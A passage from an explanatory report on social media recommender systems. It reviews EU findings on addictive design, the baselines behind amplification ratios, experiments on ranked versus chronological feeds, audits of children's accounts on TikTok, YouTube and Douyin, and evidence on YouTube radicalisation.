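The Commission made much the same case against Meta on 10 July in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), adding that Meta had ignored information about how optimising formats such as Reels and Stories could lead to excessive use. It wants slightly different changes from each company. TikTok should disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. Meta should turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, introduce breaks and make its recommender systems "less engagement-oriented". If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine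 each company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

In both cases the Commission relied on the company's risk assessments, internal data and documents, its answers to questions, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Internal data could be much stronger evidence than a study of 76 Netflix users. But the announcement about Meta describes the evidence only in general terms, and in both cases the Commission treats the interface and the recommender system together. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a teenager's night-time use the Commission attributes to infinite scroll and how much to ranking or notifications.

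TikTok called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", as Stokel-Walker reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), and promised to challenge them by every available means. However, Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok accepted in its 2025 risk assessment that recommender systems may contribute to extended use, and listed extended use as a possible source of harm to minors and adults. TikTok can, without contradiction, accept that the risk exists and maintain that it has done enough about it. Meta has the right to examine the Commission's files and reply in writing.

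Lawyers have also raised objections. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Meta decision "contestable" and describes the decision as largely strategic and symbolic. The law firm Slaughter and May asks how a platform can comply while pursuing the legitimate commercial aim of attracting users.

That question is hard to answer partly because "addiction" is a contested description of heavy use. Time spent at night and the number of times someone opens an app measure how much people use it, but a teenager may open it thirty times a day because friends keep sending messages. Evidence of compulsion would show people trying to stop and failing, or carrying on despite harm they recognise. Meinhardt and colleagues cite research that comes closer to this, in which people wanted to limit their social media use but often failed to. They also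 report that people dismiss timers and abandon blocking apps because they feel over-controlled, so failing to stick to a limit may reflect irritation with the tool as well as a lack of self-control.

The Commission's legal case rests on whether the companies assessed and reduced a risk, so it does not have to show that any particular user is addicted. The argument about harmful content does not depend on addiction either, because someone who watches for an extra half-hour out of habit, boredom or enjoyment will still see more of whatever is in the feed.

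The cases against TikTok and Meta were still at the preliminary stage in November 2026, when the Commission added a separate preliminary finding about TikTok's recommender system. That month it also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let users switch off features such as endless scrolling, The Brussels Times reported in *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). An optional switch may achieve much less than turning the features off by default. In the Netflix study, 62 per cent of participants were reluctant to let content continue automatically, yet all of them had left autoplay on. Netflix offers the setting only in a web browser, but 92 per cent of the participants typically watched on a television.

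## Amplification and the baseline it is measured against

Do users see more harmful material than they otherwise would? That is the fifth premise, and the answer depends on what "otherwise" means. Researchers usually compare two shares:

amplification ratio = share of the content in the ranked feed / share of the content in the baseline

Amplification can be expressed as the harmful share of a ranked feed divided by the harmful share under a baseline. A ratio above 1 means the system amplifies harmful content, and a ratio below 1 means it reduces it. Suppose 4 per cent of the posts in someone's ranked feed are harmful. If a chronological feed would have contained 2 per cent, the ratio is 4/2 = 2, so the system doubles the user's exposure. If the same person would have seen 6 per cent when choosing posts unaided, the ratio is 4/6 = 0.67, so the system cuts exposure by a third. A critic could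 quote the first ratio and the company the second, even if they agreed on which posts were harmful, because the baselines differ.

The ratio also doesn't measure how many harmful posts are added. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent has a ratio of 2 but adds one post in a thousand, while a rise from 20 to 30 per cent has a ratio of 1.5 and adds a hundred. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* uses a ratio for its overall results but the difference in shares for single days, because an account's chronological feed contains no toxic posts on many days and calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero.

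A feed can show users a smaller share of abusive posts but a larger number of them. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, analysed a month of viewing records from November 2021 for insults and targeted cursing that broke no rule. Such posts made up a slightly smaller share of views for users with the ranked feed than for users with the chronological one, but users with the ranked feed viewed more posts overall and so saw more abuse in total.

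### Which baseline answers which question

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed | What would change if this user switched ranking off? |
| All recent posts from followed accounts | Which of these posts does the ranking favour? |
| The user's own choices | Does the system go beyond this person's tastes? |
| Random selection | What does personalisation add? |
| The previous version of the system | Did a particular change make things worse? |

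Stray, Thorburn and Bengani argue in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (2022) that no available baseline is obviously natural or impartial. They were writing about draft laws that used "amplification" without defining it, which would have left judges to choose the baseline.

Most studies use the chronological feed as the baseline because it is easy to understand and some platforms offer it. But it has its own biases. It favours accounts that post often, has no defence against spam, and can contain a higher proportion of borderline content than a ranked feed. On Facebook, researchers would have to decide whether it includes posts from groups or posts that friends have commented on, and on YouTube, a list of every new video would be useless.

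X's ranked feed reorders posts and also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Comparing it with the chronological feed therefore measures both effects together. Epstein and colleagues avoided this in their study of values by looking only at posts from followed accounts.

People often follow accounts they first saw in the ranked feed, and those accounts' posts then appear in their chronological feed too. If the ranked feed is 4 per cent harmful and the chronological feed 2 per cent, the ratio is 2. If the user then follows some of the accounts responsible and the chronological feed rises to 3 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.33, although the ranked feed is no less harmful. Writers who learn what the ranking favours and produce more of it have the same effect. Over the years, comparison with a chronological feed can therefore come to understate the effect of ranking.

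To test whether a system pushes people beyond their tastes, the right baseline is what users would choose on their own, which researchers have to estimate. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) used people's histories as the estimate and counted how often recommended works carried warnings for things such as blood and gore. In these offline tests, personalised recommenders amplified such works least, and often recommended fewer of them than a user's history contained. In one dataset, a list of the most popular works amplified them most. A history may itself reflect earlier recommendations, though. Studies of YouTube have made a similar comparison using "counterfactual bots", which copy a real person's viewing and then follow recommendations blindly.

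### Angry and hostile posts on Twitter

In February 2023, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's ranking with two baselines. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten newest from followed accounts. Participants then rated all of these tweets, mixed in random order.

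The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own opponents | not asked | −0.17 |
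| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62 per cent of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Hostility to the other side appeared in 46 and 38 per cent respectively, so both were about 1.2 times as common in the ranked feed. The ranking clearly made the feed angrier, but more than half of the political tweets from accounts people had chosen to follow were already angry.

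Milli and colleagues used the ratings to build a second baseline, selecting from the 20 or so tweets each person had rated the ten that the person most wanted to see. These were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ten Twitter had picked, so the ranking amplified hostility relative to what users said they wanted as well as to the chronological feed. This is evidence against the defence that the system merely gives users the conflict they want.

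But the tweets people selected for themselves included fewer from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Twitter's ranking had raised the share of political tweets from the reader's opponents, from 11 to 16 per cent. A feed built on stated preferences might therefore be calmer but more one-sided. Participants may have had few civil tweets from opponents to select, because they chose from only about 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement.

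Labels from a language model showed the same pattern as the readers' ratings, so it is unlikely that readers simply misjudged the tweets' tone. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit captured each feed at a few moments at most. It also measured how people felt immediately after reading each tweet, and those feelings may not last.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data to find out which accounts gained exposure from ranking. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. The account of Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in 94 of their chronological feeds and 179 of their ranked feeds. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, whichever party the participant supported. The advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for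 how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it.

This suggests that the system favoured provocation and proximity to Musk more than conservative opinions, although a correlation can't prove it. Engagement certainly mattered, as *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* found that the ranking cut the exposure of tweets with no likes by about 88 per cent. The audit covered tweets from January and early February 2023.

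### Switching X's ranking on and off

In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, who were Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the assignment, 76 per cent of them used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. About 85 per cent said they had stayed on their assigned feed all or most of the time.

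Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The averages show what the ranking promoted:

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
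| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |

The ranking amplified conservative posts more than liberal ones, but these users still saw almost twice as many liberal posts. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell by more than half. Posts in the ranked feed averaged nearly five times as many likes (13,212 compared with 2,781).

The small conservative shift among people who gained the ranked feed showed up in several specific opinions, with nothing comparable among those who lost it:

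| Effect of switching, in percentage points | Ranking on | Ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the right-hand column is distinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain this, because that comparison had about 3,760 participants and the other had only about 1,200. The opinions that changed were mainly those of Republicans and independents.

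Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts that people keep following after they leave the ranked feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers could see which accounts people followed for only 556 of those who began on the chronological feed, and the difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. The experiment also did not switch the ranking on and then off for the same person. The people who gained the ranked feed had at some point chosen to avoid it. They were slightly older and better educated than the people who lost it, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results,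 but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could still explain part of the asymmetry.

The direction of the change may also be specific to America in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says the system promoted whatever political material was most engaging, which in this case was more conservative.

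### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The best-known evidence that ranking has little political effect comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, then called Facebook, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram and compared them with users who kept the ranked feed. The volunteers were heavy users. Those with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time a day on the platform than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more than the average, or about a fifth less time than the ranked-feed group.

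The researchers' press release, published as Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, gives the changes in content. Inverting them gives the amplification ratio of the ranked feed:

| Content | Change in the chronological feed | Ratio, ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil posts, Facebook | −43% | 1.75 |
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | +68.8% | 0.59 |
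| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | +22.1% | 0.82 |
| Political posts, Facebook | +15.2% | 0.87 |
| Political posts, Instagram | +4.8% | 0.95 |

Facebook's ranking amplified incivility by three-quarters and reduced untrustworthy content by about two-fifths, in the same feeds and over the same three months. Whether ranking amplifies "harmful content" on Facebook therefore depends on the kind of harm. On Instagram, uncivil posts were no rarer in the chronological feed than in the ranked one.

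Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains the second result by noting that Meta's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. A chronological feed removes this protection along with the preference for engagement. Both kinds of content were a small share of Facebook feeds, however, with uncivil posts averaging about 3.2 per cent and untrustworthy sources about 2.6 per cent.

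Despite these changes, the chronological feed had no significant effect on how far apart people's views on issues were, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics. Two related experiments also did not change polarisation. In one, which involved 23,000 Facebook users according to Princeton SPIA (2023), researchers removed every reshared post. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent, but people also learned less news, because resharing also spreads trustworthy reporting. In the other, researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by a third.

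The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Possible reasons are that three months was too short, that the platforms had already been around for a long time, and that people have other sources of information. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* adds that the surveys measured attitudes that are slow to change, and recommends also asking people about specific experiences with content. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users such questions and found effects.

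### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

The ranked feed in these experiments differed somewhat from Facebook's normal one because, around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that this may have led readers to attribute the effects of these emergency measures to Facebook's normal system. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent between early November 2020 and early March 2021, a period that covers roughly the second half of the experiment.

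A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have affected the result. The ratio for untrustworthy content on Facebook was 0.59. If the measures had lowered the ranked feed's share of this content by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the ratio without them would have been 0.59/0.76, or 0.78. The ordinary ranking would then have cut untrustworthy content by about a fifth instead of two-fifths. It would have amplified this content only if the measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by more than 41 per cent.

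This comparison is imperfect because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news websites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them. A surge of false claims about the election may also have hidden part of the measures' effect. The critique considerably weakens the claim about size, but probably not the finding that Facebook's ranking reduced such content at the time.

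The original researchers replied that their results applied to the ranking Facebook used during the study, and that their paper had acknowledged a different system might give different results. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta paid for the research but could not censor its findings.

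Bagchi and colleagues also conclude that Facebook could reduce people's exposure to untrustworthy news by changing its ranking, and that it did so for four months. This conclusion is consistent with both sides of the dispute. Facebook went back to its earlier system in March 2021.

### Why the results differ

The results from X and Facebook conflict less than they appear to. Neither experiment found that turning ranking off changed people's politics, and neither found any effect on dislike of the other party. The shift on X was in views about current events, and only among people new to the ranked feed. The Meta experiments took people off a ranking they already used, so they could not have detected such an effect. Facebook's ranking may still have influenced users when they first encountered it.

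The platforms also carry very different amounts of political content. Political posts made up about 13.5 per cent of Facebook feeds and 5.3 per cent of Instagram feeds in 2020, compared with about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X. The researchers classified posts differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A change in the mix of political posts will matter less to people who see few of them.

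Most of the evidence suggests that ranking amplifies hostility. It amplified incivility on Facebook in 2020 and anger on Twitter in 2023. The audit with 1,120 AI-controlled accounts found that toxic and polarising posts were more common in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one in November 2024. The exceptions are Instagram and Twitter in 2021, where Bandy and Lazovich found a slightly lower rate of abuse in Twitter's ranked feed. Twitter changed owners between that study and the later ones, and the studies defined abuse and toxicity differently, so it's hard to say whether its ranking system got worse.

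Budak, Nyhan and colleagues raise a different sceptical objection in a 2024 review in *Nature*. They argue that people see little false and inflammatory content on average, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe who are strongly motivated to seek it out. The low shares on Facebook support the first point. On the second, users' motivation is hard to separate from the effect of ranking, because following an extreme account looks like a deliberate choice even when the ranked feed introduced the user to it.

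### From politics to other harmful content

Political posts are convenient to study because researchers can label them, survey people about them and find adults willing to take part. The experiments establish two things that don't depend on the posts being political. Ranking changes the mix of what people see, beyond the effect of which accounts they follow, and a platform can show less of a category when it decides to.

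However, the sizes and directions of these effects do not carry over. The shift in opinion on X is evidence of influence but not of harm, since a post isn't harmful just because it is conservative. Hostile tweets attract replies, but users may watch a video about self-harm or dieting without responding, and platforms differ in how much weight they give to viewing. Facebook's demotion of untrustworthy sources relied on identifying repeat offenders, and there may be no equivalent for videos that are harmless individually. An average share also doesn't show whether a user saw such videos over a month or all in one night.

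The usual baseline, a chronological feed, may not exist. A thirteen-year-old who has just opened a TikTok account follows nobody, so her chronological feed is empty and there is no amplification ratio to calculate.

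## What children's accounts are shown before they search for anything

A thirteen-year-old's new account has no chronological feed for comparison, but researchers can still measure unsought exposure by counting the harmful videos the platform shows it. Most audits also run accounts that behave identically but give an adult age, to test whether the platform protects children any better than adults.

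A new account has no viewing history, a situation engineers call a cold start. The system can use the age given at sign-up, the country, the language, the device and the time of day, but otherwise has to rely on what other people watch. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) explains that TikTok goes by the country of the internet connection, not the one in the user's profile. The study's new accounts in France, Italy and Sweden got more videos in English than in the local language, perhaps because internationally popular videos fill the feed when the system knows little about the user.

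Every swipe sends a signal to the recommender system, so auditors can't use an account without sending any. Instead, they usually treat all videos the same way.

### Ages 13 and 18 on three platforms

Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues created 20 accounts with a stated age of 13 or 18 for *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, an audit published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in March 2026. There were two accounts for each combination of age, platform and way of scrolling. The passive accounts each went through 300 short videos, spending about 20 seconds on every video without liking, commenting or searching. They skipped anything that was not in English.

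| Passive scrolling | Harmful, age 13 | Harmful, age 18 | Average time to first harmful video, age 13 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts | 15.0% | 8.17% | 3 min 6 s | 3 min 31 s |
| Instagram Reels | 14.17% | 8.17% | 4 min 2 s | 4 min 12 s |
| TikTok | 7.83% | 5.67% | 3 min 49 s | 8 min 10 s |

The researchers drew their list of harms from the three platforms' own rules. It runs from hate speech and self-harm to gambling, misinformation and spam. One person labelled each video, and a second checked it only if the first had called it harmful, so some harmful videos may have gone uncounted. A third and sometimes a fourth person settled disagreements. Each researcher also ran a separate set of accounts, so one strict labeller could have raised the rate for some accounts and not others.

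They graded harmful videos as low, medium or high in severity, and nearly all were low. Low severity covered sensitive subjects treated as comedy or satire, such as a stand-up routine about political revolutions or a parody of a controversial podcaster. High severity covered content such as an aggressive racist rant or a drunk person showing off at the wheel. The breakdown by category implies that the two YouTube accounts set to age 13 got about three medium-severity videos out of 600 and none of high severity, while the two TikTok accounts set to the same age got about four of high severity. These counts are approximate because the categories add up to more than the overall rates.

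A parent who reads that 15 per cent of videos were harmful will probably not expect them to include a parody podcast. The three-minute wait before the first harmful video mostly reflects the same high rate. If 15 per cent of videos are harmful and each takes 20 seconds, the first will turn up after about seven videos, or a little over two minutes.

The evidence for an age gap on YouTube is even weaker, because the gap did not appear in a second test in the same study. Eltaher and colleagues used separate accounts to study the effect of searches, and these accounts first scrolled passively through 100 videos. At that stage, 7 per cent of the YouTube videos were harmful at both 13 and 18. On TikTok, the figures were 9 per cent at 13 and 7 per cent at 18. The YouTube gap may open only after the first 100 videos, or one of the original accounts may have been unusual, but two accounts in each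 group are too few to tell.

### Other audits of TikTok

Larger audits have not confirmed that children's accounts fare worse. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) ran 20 accounts in Italy for four days, ten with the age set to 13 and ten with it set to just over 18. A language model judged from each video's description whether it was harmful. The median share of harmful videos was 2.3 per cent for the younger accounts and 3.4 per cent for the adult ones, but two of the younger accounts had shares of about 14 and 25 per cent. Two accounts picked at random from the younger ten would have a 38 per cent chance of including at least one of these outliers, so an audit with two accounts per group can easily mislead.

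Saffari and Pierri ran three accounts for each age in each country around the New Year of 2026. They had a model judge a tenth of the videos from eight still frames, the caption and a transcript. The results for passive scrolling were:

| Country | Harmful, age 13 | Harmful, age 19 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 24.5% | 22.5% |
| Italy | 27.9% | 48.6% |
| Sweden | 23.7% | 38.4% |

In Italy and Sweden, the younger accounts got considerably less harmful material than the 19-year-olds, which suggests that TikTok's age protections have some effect there. In France, the protections made no visible difference. Sexually suggestive videos were the largest category. The model's labels matched those of human labellers only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

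Three teams audited TikTok using accounts set to age 13 and put the share of harmful material at about 2, 8 and 24 to 28 per cent. These figures are not comparable because the teams' definitions and judges differed so much. TikTok may also have changed between the audits, and it may treat countries differently. None of the figures is a usable estimate of how much harmful material TikTok shows children. Comparisons between ages within one audit are safer because the same judge assessed both groups.

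Searching made a much larger difference than age. When Saffari and Pierri's accounts later searched for harm-related terms, between 35 and 56 per cent of the results were harmful. Afterwards, the amount of harmful content in the feed returned to its earlier level.

### Antisemitic videos on TikTok and Rumble

A feed can show users content they did not seek even after it has learned something about them, such as when a teenager searches for climate protests and is shown antisemitism. For *Amplifying Antisemitism* (2026), analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, opened ten British TikTok accounts in September 2025 with a stated age of 15. They operated each account by hand for six 15-minute sessions. Eight accounts searched for assigned topics during two of these sessions, and two controls searched for nothing. A bot then scrolled for 15 minutes a day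 over 14 days, spending at least a minute on each video that matched the account's interests and skipping the others. The accounts watched more than 5,500 videos in this phase.

One account had searched for phrases such as "alpha male" and "high value man". It was shown antisemitic conspiracy theories after about an hour, and its last manual session included four videos that supported Hitler and either denied or celebrated the Holocaust. An account that had searched for left-wing causes, including refugee support, was shown videos about a "Zionist occupied government". A third had searched for antisemitic code words, which explains much of what it was shown.

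Only the two control accounts were used to test a feed without searches, and they got mostly videos about culture and lifestyle. ISD reports that users without political interests were much less likely to get antisemitic content. The other accounts show that TikTok can move from an ordinary interest to extreme material that the user never looked for. It is unclear how often this happens, because *Amplifying Antisemitism* gives no overall share of antisemitic videos. The analysts also watched relevant videos to the end and copied links to the most relevant ones to prompt the system, so they may have signalled more interest than a curious teenager would.

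The analysts used no accounts for the work on Rumble, a video site popular with right-wing users that anyone can watch without signing up. Between January and July 2025, they collected 4,412 videos from "Editor's Picks", a list on the home page that is the same for children and adults. They narrowed these to 254 by searching the descriptions for keywords, and a language model flagged possibly antisemitic passages in 17 of them. Analysts then reviewed these passages, which included slurs and claims that Israel's intelligence service had helped to carry out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

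Seventeen videos are 0.4 per cent of the list, though the keyword search probably missed remarks partway through long broadcasts. The finding is good evidence that Rumble promotes some openly antisemitic videos to everyone, including children, but it is no evidence of what a personalised feed shows a child.

### Douyin and Kwai

The largest measurement comes from China. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 186,727 videos from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and its rival Kwai. They looked for videos that feature or target teenagers and could foreseeably hurt them. Their classifier flagged 10,268, or 6.11 per cent, of the 168,165 videos from standard feeds in July, October and December 2025. Just over half of the flagged videos showed minors in a sexualised way, for example in suggestive dances, and another 17 per cent showed dangerous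 stunts.

The team used accounts with stated ages from 12 to 17. Three had no history, and nine had first liked 10 to 20 ordinary videos and followed 30 to 50 ordinary creators. After that, the accounts only watched videos. The stated age made no consistent difference to the share of harmful videos, and changing the gender or location changed that share by less than a percentage point.

The 6.11 per cent figure comes from a classifier that makes mistakes, and the true share for the whole period probably lies between 3 and 7 per cent. In a test on 175 harmless videos, the classifier wrongly flagged six, or 3.43 per cent. At that rate, about half the videos it flagged in real feeds would be harmless, and the true share would be about 3 per cent. However, the researchers also tried Youth Mode, a restricted version of both apps, and found no harmful videos among 8,551. An error rate of 3.43 per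 cent would have produced about 290 false alarms there, so the classifier evidently makes fewer mistakes on at least some kinds of video.

The feeds also changed considerably over time, which an average doesn't show. In September 2025 the Chinese government began a crackdown on harmful videos involving minors. The share of videos flagged on one account without a history fell from 14.64 per cent in July to 2.90 per cent in October, and was 3.13 per cent in December. The drop was nearly the same on an account with a history. Two accounts without a comparison group can't prove that the crackdown caused the drop, but the size and timing make it the most likely explanation.

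Users' behaviour affected their feeds far more than their identity did. On 6 December the researchers used one account to open the comments on more than 50 harmful videos, without liking or writing anything. The next day, 51 per cent of the account's feed was harmful, compared with 4 per cent in October. The share fell to 12 or 13 per cent within a week.

### From scripted accounts to children

These accounts don't behave like real children. Saffari and Pierri's script left each video after half a second to a second, and a platform could easily treat that as a rejection of every video. Spending exactly 20 seconds on every video is also odd, because it means finishing the shortest ones and abandoning the long ones. Zhou and colleagues add that simulated accounts produce little activity data and may trigger a platform's defences against bots, which could change what the accounts are shown.

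A platform's filters may also work better on real users. After some weeks, a system can often infer from what someone watches that the user is a child, and may learn which videos that child rejects. A new account provides neither signal. Research that Eltaher and colleagues cite suggests that young people actively shape their feeds and avoid material they don't want. These effects would make audits of new accounts overstate how much harmful material established users see.

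But there is an equally good reason to think they understate it. Platforms mostly rely on the age users give, and many children give a false one. A twelve-year-old who claims to be 19 gets an adult's feed, and an audit of accounts registered with a child's true age won't detect this.

The objections are weaker for the first 10 to 20 videos, the stage for which Howard and colleagues recommend scripted accounts. At 20 seconds a video, that stage lasts roughly three to seven minutes. All three platforms showed Eltaher and colleagues' passive accounts, registered as 13-year-olds, something harmful within about four minutes on average. The rates over 300 videos are a less reliable guide to what a child would see.

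Neither Eltaher and colleagues nor ISD published a reply from the companies, so the companies' published policies are the closest substitute. TikTok automatically restricts some material for users aged 13 to 17. YouTube uses machine learning to find videos that should be age-restricted, and it asked for a parent's supervision when the researchers registered an account for a 13-year-old. The researchers chose the least restrictive parental settings to represent children whose parents take little interest. YouTube could therefore fairly answer that the 15 per cent reflects its weakest protection. All the companies could also point out that much low-severity material breaks no rule, which the researchers accept.

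The platforms' protections have gaps. Xue and colleagues found that TikTok sometimes blocked the English word "alcohol" when a young account searched for it, but returned results for the Italian "alcol". TikTok removed more than 153 million videos in the last three months of 2024, but that total does not measure how many harmful videos children saw before TikTok removed them.

These objections do not change the finding that accounts that gave a child's age and searched for nothing were shown some harmful videos on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Douyin and Kwai, even if most were mild. The evidence does not support a general claim that platforms show children more harmful material than adults. That claim rests on one small study, and the larger TikTok audits mostly point the other way. Even a low rate can matter, though. Xue and colleagues cite an estimate that the median TikTok user watches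 about 90 videos a day. At a rate of four high-severity videos in 600, a child who watched that many would see one every day or two, although four videos are too few to establish a dependable rate.

### What real children's phones can add

Records from children's own phones would avoid most of these problems, but few exist. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 683 pupils aged 12 to 17 at two Chinese schools. In each age group, between 87 and 96 per cent said they had seen at least one of the listed kinds of harmful content. About half of those aged 14 and 15 had seen dangerous stunts or reckless driving. Zhou and colleagues did not ask whether the videos had come from the feed, a search or a friend, so their survey cannot show how much of this exposure was unsought. Most pupils said they rarely or never felt uncomfortable with what they saw.

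People also struggle to remember hundreds of short videos accurately, and *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* explains that teenagers' estimates of even their total time online are unreliable. *Characterizing In Vivo Exposure to Alcohol Content in the Media* gets closer to daily life. It found that adolescents often encountered alcohol-related content on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, much of it from influencers and the drinks industry. The paper still calls for more objective measures, such as data donation.

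Donated records often cover a single platform, or list what a teenager posted and liked but not what scrolled past, according to *Improving the Science of Adolescent Social Media and Mental Health*. Studying unsought exposure requires a record of what scrolled past, which software that takes frequent screenshots would capture. But the screenshots would also show friends who never agreed to take part, and could include illegal images of minors. The platforms face none of these obstacles, and could report how often new teenage accounts get videos that moderators later remove or restrict to adults.

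## Whether YouTube leads viewers step by step to extremism

The audits of children's accounts counted harmful videos but did not measure whether each was more extreme than the last. The oldest charge against recommender systems is that they lead viewers to increasingly extreme content, and it mostly concerns YouTube. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made it famous in The New York Times in 2018. She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, videos of Hillary Clinton to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging to ones about ultramarathons. She said YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) call her article one of the clearest statements of the theory in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

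The theory requires four things to happen to the same viewer. The viewer starts with fairly ordinary videos, YouTube's recommendations become more extreme as the viewer follows them, the viewer clicks on them or lets them play, and the viewer ends up watching material they would not have watched otherwise. A white nationalist who gets more white nationalist videos doesn't meet the first condition, because they were already watching such material. The last condition is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what the same person would have watched without the recommendations.

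### Commenters who moved towards the alt-right

An early study, *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble* (O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues, 2013), began with YouTube channels that extreme-right Twitter accounts had linked to. It found that YouTube was highly likely to recommend more extreme-right material to anyone who opened one of these channels' videos, so the finding applies to viewers who were already watching such material.

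Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for people moving toward extremism. They sorted 281 channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss contentious subjects such as race and IQ. Members of the "alt-lite" deny being white supremacists but entertain related ideas, and the alt-right includes people who want a white ethnostate. The researchers added 68 media channels for comparison and collected 72 million comments, which let them follow nearly six million commenters from year to year.

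In 2017, about 1.25 million people commented only on channels in the two milder communities. Of those the researchers could still trace in 2018, about 12 per cent commented on an alt-right video that year, most of them only once or twice. That was more than 60,000 people, or about 5 per cent of the original group. Among traceable people who had commented only on the media channels, roughly 5 per cent commented on an alt-right video.

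The researchers also looked at the earlier comments of people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018. Around 40 per cent of them had in some earlier year commented only on the milder channels, while no more than 6 per cent had started with the media channels. So most people in the milder communities did not move to the alt-right, but those who did made up a large part of its audience.

This is good evidence that people moved, but much weaker evidence about why. The hosts in these communities appeared on one another's shows. Joe Rogan, for example, interviewed a YouTuber who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer, and a listener could follow that chain without a recommender system. Commenters are also an unusual minority of viewers, and some might be arguing with the video, although the researchers found only five critical comments in a random sample of 900.

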